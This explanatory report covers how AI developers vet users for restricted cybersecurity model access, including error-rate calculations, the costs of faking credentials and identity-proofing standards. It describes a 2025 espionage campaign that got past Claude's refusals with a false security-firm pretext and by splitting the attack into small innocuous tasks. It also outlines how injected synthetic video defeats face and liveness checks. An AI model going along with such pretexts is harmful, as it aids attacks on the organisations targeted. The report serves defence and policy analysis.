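# Identity Checks, Credentials and Vetting for Security Users of Restricted AI

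## Why AI developers vet security users, and what they have to decide

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict how most customers can use their models for computer security. Users with ordinary accounts can have their code reviewed and known bugs fixed. If they ask for help breaking into something, the model will often refuse, or an automated filter will block the request. Each company also runs a trusted access programme that relaxes these restrictions for people and organisations it has vetted. Vetting means deciding whether to trust an applicant, and checking a passport is one part of it.

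A few terms from the security trade come up constantly:

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's own developers don't yet know about.
- An exploit is code, or a technique, that puts a vulnerability to use.
- A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.
- A red team is a group that imitates a real attacker against an organisation that has authorised it.
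- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

### One request, two possible senders

Attackers want most of the same things from a model as defenders do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to patch the code or someone about to break into a system that runs it. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to show that it matters, and a working exploit is the most convincing way to do that, but an attacker can use the same exploit against any unpatched copy of the program. Reading a request more closely doesn't help much, because the difference lies in who sent it and what they do next. OpenAI concluded in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

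Refusing everybody would block valuable defensive work, though it would be simpler than vetting. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's strongest security model found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. OpenAI also argues that defenders should get a head start because capable models from many providers, including open-weight models that anyone can download, will soon be widely available.

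An applicant wrongly approved for OpenAI's higher level of trusted access gets a model that completes far more advanced security requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a test set of such requests, which included building chains of exploits and bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with the first level of trusted access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model reserved for the higher level, completed 95.0%. These figures measure willingness on requests OpenAI picked itself, and they are weak evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with the answers.

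### The false security firm of 2025

Before either programme existed, a user could simply state a profession in the conversation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that ran on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used the tool to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

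Anthropic trains Claude to refuse that kind of work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. Anthropic's shorter summary says instead that they told Claude it was itself an employee of such a firm. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent. The cover story was plausible partly because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, which a real firm would also use. It worked until the sustained activity triggered detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

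The attackers needed only a sentence to tell the lie. Asking for a passport or a company registration would have made lying harder, though probably not too hard for a state-backed group, so the case is better evidence against taking a user's word than for any particular check. It also shows that a model can't tell whether a user is being truthful from the conversation alone, because the user supplies all the context, so somebody has to check facts outside it.

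### The two programmes in December 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, with an invitation-only track for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, to those it had verified most thoroughly. The programme now carries the name of the wider Daybreak initiative, which began in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. It introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and is giving it first to a limited number of Red customers, with added requirements for identity and account security (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

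Anthropic, by contrast, began with a short list of organisations. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work its new safeguards would block. That programme at first covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier.

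The table gives the terms on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page and on the equivalent page from OpenAI.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
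| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Testing of power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and the like | None set |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking of patches | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | None given |

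Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several of OpenAI's general models but keeps the standard safeguards on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An organisation needs Red for fewer refusals on those two, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. In August, OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few hold Red as exceptions.

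Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. An organisation that asks for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Approval covers an organisation's own security work, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for that work. Customers who reach Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting AI models, also need Anthropic's approval.

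Neither company gives approved users an unrestricted model. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data at every tier, and keeps its safeguards in other fields, such as biology. OpenAI warns that some blocks can remain even under Red. A commercial contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

### Six questions inside the word "legitimate"

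Both programmes exist to admit "legitimate" security users. Deciding whether a user is legitimate involves at least six questions, and evidence that answers one can be almost useless for another.

1. Is the person real? A government photo ID, compared with a live picture of the applicant, bears on this. It ties the account to a human being with a name and reveals nothing about what that human being does all day.
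2. Is the organisation real? Here the evidence is a registration number, an address, an email domain and, more tellingly, signs of actual business such as customers and published services.
3. Are they competent? Certifications, published research, redacted test reports and CVE credits (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, often crediting the finder) all help. A developer cares about skill mainly because it supports the applicant's account of their job. Good attackers have it too.
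4. Are they authorised for this work? The best evidence is permission from whoever owns the system, in a contract or a signed scope of work. Permission belongs to a particular job, so a tester with one client's blessing in March may have nobody's in April. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which still leaves the applicant vouching for itself.
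5. Do they mean well? No document proves this. Developers work from indirect signs: a long clean record, references, a signed promise that gives them legal recourse, and the way the person uses the model once admitted. Anthropic by default keeps the data of everyone in its programme so that it can watch for misuse.
6. Can they keep the access from others? This turns on logins that resist phishing, keys that expire quickly, devices the organisation controls and background checks on staff. From September 2026 OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices used to log in, for individual Daybreak accounts.

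Some real attackers would do well on the questions about identity and competence but badly on others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies, and used Claude to search for zero-days around the clock. Two of its operators were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive role at another, QiAnXin.

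Another attacker in the same review, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they were extorting. If the claim is true (the attacker is the only source for it), the payments would have looked like honest research in a public record. Checking the bounty record more closely wouldn't have revealed the extortion, because bounties are evidence of skill, not intent.

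The sixth question differs from the others because an applicant can pass the first five honestly and still do damage. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the secret strings that let software use an AI account. The traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners. A developer that vetted those owners would have learned nothing about the hacktivist.

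### Whom the vetting has to keep out

A check that stops one kind of attacker may barely slow another, so calling a check "strong" means little unless the attacker is specified. This report assesses checks against four kinds of attacker.

Opportunists work alone or in small groups, with little money and no organisation behind them, and take whatever access is easiest to get. Form-filling and an ID check may be enough to send them elsewhere, but those who get in can still do harm. The hacktivist with the stolen keys tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. Anthropic concludes from such cases that technical sophistication no longer separates state operations from lone operators, because AI supplies the missing skill. They still differ in how much they can spend on looking respectable, which is the difference that matters for vetting.

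Criminal groups have money, can spend weeks or months on an attempt, and can buy stolen identities. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's review attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. It also kept a stock of exchange and marketplace accounts that had already passed identity checks. Anthropic warns that groups now seek restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. It documents credential theft in the most detail, so it is unclear how often criminals apply under false pretences. The review found no malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's most capable models.

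A state agency, or a contractor working for one, can supply almost any evidence a developer might ask for, because it can own a real registered company with trained staff and paying customers. The group behind the 2025 campaign falls into this category, as does a Russian operation in Anthropic's review that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links that operation to the espionage group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard. An agency can also skip the application and steal access from a customer who already has it.

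The insider works for an organisation that deserves its approval but misuses the resulting access for money, out of a grievance or on someone else's orders. The insider passes every check made at the time of application because the passport is genuine, the employer exists and the certificates were earned.

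## Setting the standard: error rates, rare attackers and the cost of faking

Any check on applicants will sometimes let in an attacker (a false acceptance) and sometimes turn away a legitimate user (a false rejection). Making a check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Anthropic wrote on an earlier version of its help page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, describes its checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

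A developer can work out roughly how strict its checks need to be before deciding whether to ask for passports, certificates or client references. The calculation is simple, but most people guess the answer badly.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are hostile. A check stops 90% of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate applicants. These figures are made up.

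| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Admitted | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 rejected applicants are hostile, or about 3.5%. A reviewer who treated a failed check as proof of bad intent would be wrong more than 96% of the time. This is because the base rate, the share of hostile people among all applicants, is low. Legitimate applicants outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful rejections.

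The result depends heavily on that base rate. If 200 applicants are hostile instead of 20, the same check admits 20 attackers, and 27% of the people it rejects are hostile. If only two are hostile, that share falls to 0.4%. A developer can't easily work out the true rate from its own records, because refused applicants rarely reveal what they had planned and successful attackers try not to get caught.

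### The polygraph calculation

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes a similar calculation for the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The Department of Energy was using it to look for spies among its staff. The calculation assumes 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must look before it counts as a fail.

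| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses most of the spies. Declaring everyone loyal without any test would be right 99.9% of the time, so a vendor's claim that a check is "99% accurate" means little when attackers are rare. The Council thought a real polygraph would score below 0.90 in screening, and judged both settings unacceptable for the department. The department later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

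A more accurate test catches the same share of spies with fewer false alarms, which moving the pass mark can't do. If examiners set the pass mark to catch half the spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 produces about three times as many false alarms per spy caught as one with 0.90, according to the National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*.

The Council wanted agencies to treat a failed polygraph test only as a reason to investigate further, if they used the polygraph at all. It also noted that no more accurate follow-up test existed. AI developers have better ways to follow up, such as telephoning a client or asking for a contract. In the invented example, reviewing 517 files is manageable and could clear most of the 499 people wrongly flagged, but it would not catch the two attackers who had already passed.

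### One group, ten applications

So far each hostile applicant has applied once. Suppose instead that one hostile group applies ten times under separate identities, with a 10% chance of passing each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 35% (0.9^10), so the group gets in at least once about 65% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the check would have to stop about 99.5% of hostile applications instead of 90%.

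Real attempts are rarely independent. If all ten identities come from the same forger and the check either detects that forger's work or doesn't, the chance of getting in stays near 10%, but a success brings ten accounts. A group that learns from each refusal could have a better than 65% chance of getting in. Anthropic's seven-day reapplication rule reduces the harm of a false rejection to an honest applicant, who can return with better evidence. A dishonest applicant can do the same, though the developer can see the earlier refusal if the name hasn't changed.

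The developer should therefore set its target for the probability that a determined group gets in at all, not for the error rate per application. That probability depends heavily on how easily the group can produce another convincing applicant.

### How much harm one mistake does

Whether two hostile users are too many depends on what they can do with access. In the invented example, the applicants who passed include about 4,740 legitimate users for every hostile one. Admitting them is worthwhile only if one false acceptance does less harm than 4,740 false rejections. Those who failed include about 28 legitimate users for every hostile one, so rejecting them is worthwhile only if one false acceptance does more harm than 28 false rejections.

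The check is useful when a false acceptance is between 28 and 4,740 times as bad as a false rejection. Below that range, the developer might as well let everyone in, and above it, the developer needs further evidence before admitting anybody.

The general version is the Bayes classification rule, which the National Research Council describes in an appendix on combining tests. It picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. Applied to vetting, it means admitting an applicant when

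P(evidence | legitimate) / P(evidence | hostile) > (h × A) / ((1 − h) × R)

Here h is the share of applicants who are hostile, A is the harm from a false acceptance and R is the harm from a false rejection. The left side is how many times more likely a legitimate applicant is to produce the evidence than a hostile one. For a pass in the invented example, it is 95% divided by 10%, or 9.5. With h = 0.002, the limit on A/R is again about 4,740.

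Nobody can measure A precisely, but it clearly differs between access tiers. Wrongly approving someone for Daybreak Red gives them access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI used that model to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system that could let an intruder gain extra privileges. The number of people each approval covers also matters. An Anthropic approval covers up to 75 users at Red Team Access and up to 25 at Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit.

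R isn't zero either. A refused defender falls back on models whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Losing access is probably worse than never getting it. Similarly, the National Research Council says that wrongly failing a job applicant is usually a much less serious error than wrongly suspecting an employee who has built up skills specific to the post. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes holding Blue access for over a month, losing it through a fault and then failing the repeat verification. If the account is accurate, at least one of the two verification decisions was wrong.

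In April 2026 Anthropic kept to its hand-picked list because it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI was opening its tools to many more users (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Hand-picking makes false acceptances very unlikely but leaves out nearly every legitimate researcher in the world. The National Research Council thought elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs in national security screening. For AI access, the companies mostly make them alone, although the US government takes part in Anthropic's Specialized reviews.

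### What it costs to fake the evidence

A check that stops 90% of attackers today may stop far fewer once they know what it requires. How far they adapt depends on how much they are willing to spend, which economists usually analyse as a problem of costly signalling.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can't tell which applicants are productive before hiring them. In his simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the others half that. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

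Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers must spend y* to meet it, so they don't bother if y* is above 1. The more productive workers spend only y*/2, which is worth it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful. If y* is below 1, everybody meets it and the employer can't tell the groups apart.

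In Spence's example both groups gain the same amount from passing. An attacker may value access far more than an honest applicant does, so vetting has to satisfy two separate conditions:

- Faking the evidence costs an attacker more than access is worth to them.
- Producing it honestly costs a legitimate applicant less than access is worth to them.

An opportunist might expect to make $5,000 from access to a restricted model (again, the figures are invented). Faking a working security firm, with qualified staff and a client who will answer the phone, might cost $50,000, so the opportunist would go elsewhere. A state agency might value the same access at several million dollars and may already own a suitable firm for other reasons, so applying would take little more than an afternoon of paperwork. If a developer kept raising the requirement to deter the agency, it would lose its honest small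 firms long before the agency gave up.

The overall error rate doesn't show this difference. If a check stops 18 of 20 attackers, the two who get through are likely to be the best funded and may also be able to do the most with the access. The National Research Council had the same worry about the polygraph, because the people who posed major security threats had the most reason to learn countermeasures.

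Good evidence tends to be a by-product of honest work. A firm that has tested clients' systems for five years already has contracts and clients, whereas an attacker has to create them. A signed promise is much weaker evidence, because a liar risks only legal action, and that risk is small for somebody abroad using a false name. Anthropic's higher tiers rely partly on such promises, since an organisation attests that it runs background checks on its staff. Other requirements don't depend on the applicant's word. In Anthropic's developer console, for example, a workspace at either higher tier stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys. This protects against theft, but a dishonest firm can do it as easily as an honest one.

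Evidence can also cost more than it is worth. Autor, in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, draws this lesson from Spence's model, in which workers can spend more on proving their ability than society gains from knowing it. The same is true of a researcher who buys a certificate only to satisfy an application form.

Strictness and the cost of faking reinforce each other. Suppose access is worth $50,000 to a criminal group, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the group needs a new identity each time and has no other use for the old ones. An attempt is then worth $5,000, so the group would lose money on average if each identity cost $10,000 to build. If each cost $200, ten attempts would cost at most $2,000 and be well worth making. Tests of company-formation agents, which register firms for clients, give some idea of how easily an attacker can obtain a registered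 company to use in a fake identity.

### When two pieces of evidence count as one

Adding a second check seems like an easy way to reduce errors. The table below adds one to the invented example, with the same error rates as the first.

| Rule | Hostile applicants admitted, of 20 | Legitimate applicants rejected, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 2 | 499 |
| Two independent checks, applicant must pass both | 0.2 on average | 973 |
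| Two independent checks, developer rejects only those who fail both | 3.8 on average | 25 |
| Two checks that always give the same answer | 2 | 499 |

Requiring people to pass both checks cuts false acceptances tenfold and nearly doubles false rejections. Rejecting only those who fail both cuts false rejections tenfold and nearly doubles false acceptances. The National Research Council points out that the error rates multiply like this only if the tests are independent, and that any overlap between them reduces the gain.

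Identity documents often depend on one another. If an applicant used a passport to open a bank account and register a company, the bank statement and company registration both rest on the passport, so the three documents are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Suppose a forged passport has a 10% chance of getting past the developer, and a forger who succeeds has a 90% chance of also holding a matching bank account. Requiring a bank statement as well lowers the forger's overall chance from 10% to 9%. An independent second check that the forger also had a 10% chance of passing would lower it to 1%.

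Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can consult itself, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's own page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This protects well against doctored copies, but it doesn't help when the registry entry is genuine and the person who filed it lied.

It also matters whether applicants need one item on a list or all of them. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs any one of four kinds of proof, while a smaller firm without any of them has to meet four conditions together. When any one item is enough, the check is only as strong as the item an attacker can most easily obtain. Requiring every item makes cheating harder, provided that the items come from different places, but it also turns away more honest firms.

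### A procedure for matching evidence to tier

The National Research Council recommends starting from the goals of a screening policy, predicting what each option would do, and checking whether the choice survives different assumptions. For trusted access, that could look like this:

1. Describe the worst that one wrongly approved applicant could do at this tier, beyond what an ordinary account or a freely downloadable model already allows. Count everyone the approval covers.
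2. Name the attacker the tier has to keep out, and estimate what access is worth to that attacker. For basic defensive work this may be an opportunist. For tools that write exploits it has to include criminal groups, and for testing power grids it has to include states.
3. Decide how many false rejections are worth accepting to prevent one false acceptance. Set the limit on false acceptances per attacking group, allowing for repeated attempts.
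4. List the evidence that honest applicants at this tier already have, including small firms and independent researchers if they are eligible. Estimate what each item would cost the named attacker to fake, and drop items that burden honest applicants more than attackers.
5. Trace every item back to the document or person it rests on. Count items with the same origin once.
6. Work out both error rates for several guesses at the share of hostile applicants. If the check rejects too many honest people, give those who fail a closer review. If too many attackers pass, add evidence from a new source.
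7. If nothing honest applicants could reasonably supply would cost the attacker more than access is worth, stop adding paperwork. Reduce what the tier unlocks, limit the number of users, or watch their activity more closely.

The last step will come up most often at the top tiers, where a state is the likeliest attacker and paperwork costs it least.

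## Verifying a person: documents, faces and login keys

Both companies ask an individual applicant to prove who they are, which the security industry calls identity proofing. The most detailed public standard for it is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines cover US federal agencies and the services that check identities for them. AI developers don't have to follow them, but they are a useful benchmark because they divide identity proofing into steps and set numerical limits on how often some of those steps may fail.

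1. **Resolution.** The checker collects enough details to single out one person, normally a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number such as a passport number.
2. **Validation.** The checker examines the document for signs of forgery and compares its details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them. A forger who copies the look of a driving licence perfectly still needs a name and number that match those records.
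3. **Verification.** The checker confirms that the document belongs to the applicant, usually by comparing faces. Posting a code to the address on record is another way. NIST bans quiz questions about the applicant's past, which anyone with stolen personal data might answer.
4. **Enrolment.** The checker opens an account for the person and binds a login method to it. A notice also goes to the person's confirmed address, so that the victim of a stolen identity has a chance to object.

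NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs).

| Level | Where it happens | Evidence | What it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Online or in person | One fair, strong or superior item | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | Online or in person | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents |
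| IAL3 | In person, or at a supervised kiosk, with a trained agent | As for IAL2, plus a face image or other biometric that the checker keeps | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

The grades of evidence depend on how carefully the issuer checked the person and how well others can confirm the result. A phone or bank account can count as fair evidence. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, has its owner's photo and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a modern passport with a chip, also contains data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, so a checker can tell whether the data has been altered.

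### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, an identity-checking firm. Anthropic asks for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie taken with a phone, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. Applicants get several attempts, since most failures come from problems like blurry photos. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal. OpenAI combines a government ID check with know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026).

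Neither company claims a NIST level on its help pages. A passport counts as superior evidence only if the checker verifies the signature on its chip. A photograph of the passport counts as strong evidence, and one strong document is enough for IAL1 but not for IAL2. A photograph of a passport and a selfie would therefore not meet IAL2 unless Persona also reads the chip or checks something else, such as a phone account. No check that an applicant completes at home on their own phone can meet IAL3.

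Passing Persona's check doesn't guarantee approval. In the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April describes completing the check on a new account and then reading that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". Because the message combines two possible reasons, an honest applicant has to guess what to fix. OpenAI also says it removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It told them to reapply but didn't promise approval.

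### How a passkey resists phishing

An identity check happens once, but an approved account might last for years. OpenAI therefore has a separate rule for how individual members log in. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on a stricter login setting from 1 June. It later announced that, from 1 September, they would also need a passkey stored on a physical device. Its current help page gives existing users until 1 October.

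A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys:

1. At registration, the user's device creates the pair for one particular website. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public key.
2. At login, the website sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser tells the device which web address is asking. The device signs the number with the private key only if the address matches the one it registered with.
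4. The website checks the signature using the public key.

Phishing lures someone to a fake login page. The attacker receives any password or texted six-digit code entered there and can use the code on the real site within seconds. A passkey instead has the device sign in with a signature tied to the site's address, so the victim has nothing to type. The fake page has a different address, so the device won't produce a signature that works on the real site, even if the victim is fooled.

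Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so somebody who takes over that account may be able to copy them. OpenAI lets members keep a synced passkey as a second way to sign in, but they must also register at least one hardware key to use for Daybreak. A hardware key's private key can't leave the device. The stricter setting also turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, since an attacker could otherwise get around the passkey by claiming to have lost it. A user who loses every login method and recovery key may therefore lose the account for good. Organisations have their own onboarding process, and in April OpenAI said they could simply attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins.

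Identity proofing and login security solve different problems. A researcher with a genuine passport can still lose the account to a thief if the password is weak, and an impostor who got through with a forged passport can secure the account with a hardware key. NIST therefore grades logins on a separate three-level scale. NIST requires the middle level to offer a phishing-resistant option, and its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* make phishing resistance compulsory at the top level.

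The two controls are linked in one case, when individuals lose Daybreak access because they weakened their login settings. They then have to verify their identity again, which makes sense because someone else may have gained control of the account while it was less protected.

### Keys that expire

Software often logs in to an AI model with an API key, which works for anyone who has it. Anthropic currently asks organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins, as the higher tiers already do, and will stop accepting API keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead. A program using it presents a signed token from the platform it runs on and receives access that soon expires,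 so there is no long-lived secret to steal.

A key that expires after seven days and is stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. Seven-day expiry would have forced the hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys to keep stealing new ones. It would have done much less against the Russian-speaking group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Removing the keys is a better defence, although an intruder who controls an approved customer's servers can still send requests from those servers.

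### How often remote checks fail

NIST sets maximum error rates for some parts of an identity check. The table matches them to what an impostor might present.

| What the impostor presents | Control that should stop it | Most that NIST lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A forged document with the impostor's own photo | Document validation | 10% |
| A stranger's real document and the impostor's own face | Face matching | 0.01% |
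| A real document and a mask, photo or replayed video of its owner | Liveness detection | Just under 7% |
| A real document and synthetic video fed into the software | Camera checks and forgery detection | No limit set |
| A real document and its willing owner | None | Nearly everyone |

Face matching is the strongest control in this table, but the 0.01% figure applies to ordinary mismatches between different people, and relatives or lookalikes would pass more often. An impostor can also get around face matching by putting their own photo on a forged document. Their face will match the photo, so only document validation and the comparison with official records can catch the forgery.

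Independent tests suggest that many commercial products fail to meet even the 10% limit for documents. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document checkers on Maryland and California IDs and on fakes supplied through a government forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted more fakes than the department's threshold allowed. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to be accepted as a genuine document was. One product did well on both measures. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, and a checker may well do worse on a document it rarely processes than on a California licence.

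Liveness detection is meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. Active systems require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse the images. The same department tested six active and twelve passive systems. Three of the active systems and one of the passive ones stopped enough attacks to meet the department's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The successful passive system let through 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round, half the systems had error rates of 2% or less on printed photos and screens, but one failed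 88% of the time. Because systems vary this much, a statement that an applicant "passed a liveness check" means little without the name of the product and its test results.

Systems did better at matching a selfie to the photo on an ID. Ten of sixteen met all the department's thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

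Some identity verification products wrongly reject people from certain demographic groups more often than others. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five commercial products by having volunteers photograph their ID and their face for each one, in random order. One product wrongly rejected about 10% of people, with similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. NIST allows the error rate for any demographic group to be at most 25% higher than the overall rate.

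### Synthetic video

A mask or a photo on a screen leaves traces such as glare, flat lighting or the texture of paper. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds altered images directly into the checking software. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this removes many of the physical traces detectors look for, leaving only subtle inconsistencies in the image.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) sets out the problem formally. A typical system approves an applicant if two functions both succeed:

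FV(x, v) = Verified and LD(V) = Detected

Face verification compares the photo on the document with a frame from the applicant's video, while liveness detection checks the whole video for signs of life. An attacker who has the victim's document can use its photo to generate a moving face in real time. The generated face passes face verification because it resembles the victim, and it passes liveness detection because it blinks or turns when instructed. Both checks rely on the same video, so one good forgery can defeat them together.

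NIST warns that every form of remote proofing is vulnerable to some extent, including a live video call with a trained agent. It requires services to look for virtual cameras and modified phones, analyse images for tampering, and add unpredictable requests during live calls, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. It also says liveness checks make injection harder but do not cover every case. The Homeland Security error rates for liveness come from attacks shown to a camera, so they are a poor guide to how a product handles injected video.

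### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers with foreign companies to earn money for the state. A UN expert panel reported in 2024 that the workers bring in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. They have to pose as other people, and they have deceived employers who looked at documents, held video interviews and ordered background checks.

In July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison in the largest US prosecution of a helper. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, affected 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that workers abroad could control them and appear to be in the United States. Prosecutors call this a laptop farm.

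In July 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise deception, reported that it had hired a software engineer who used a stolen identity. The engineer had passed four video interviews, a background check and calls to references. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The application photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud when the new employee's laptop started loading malware soon after it arrived.

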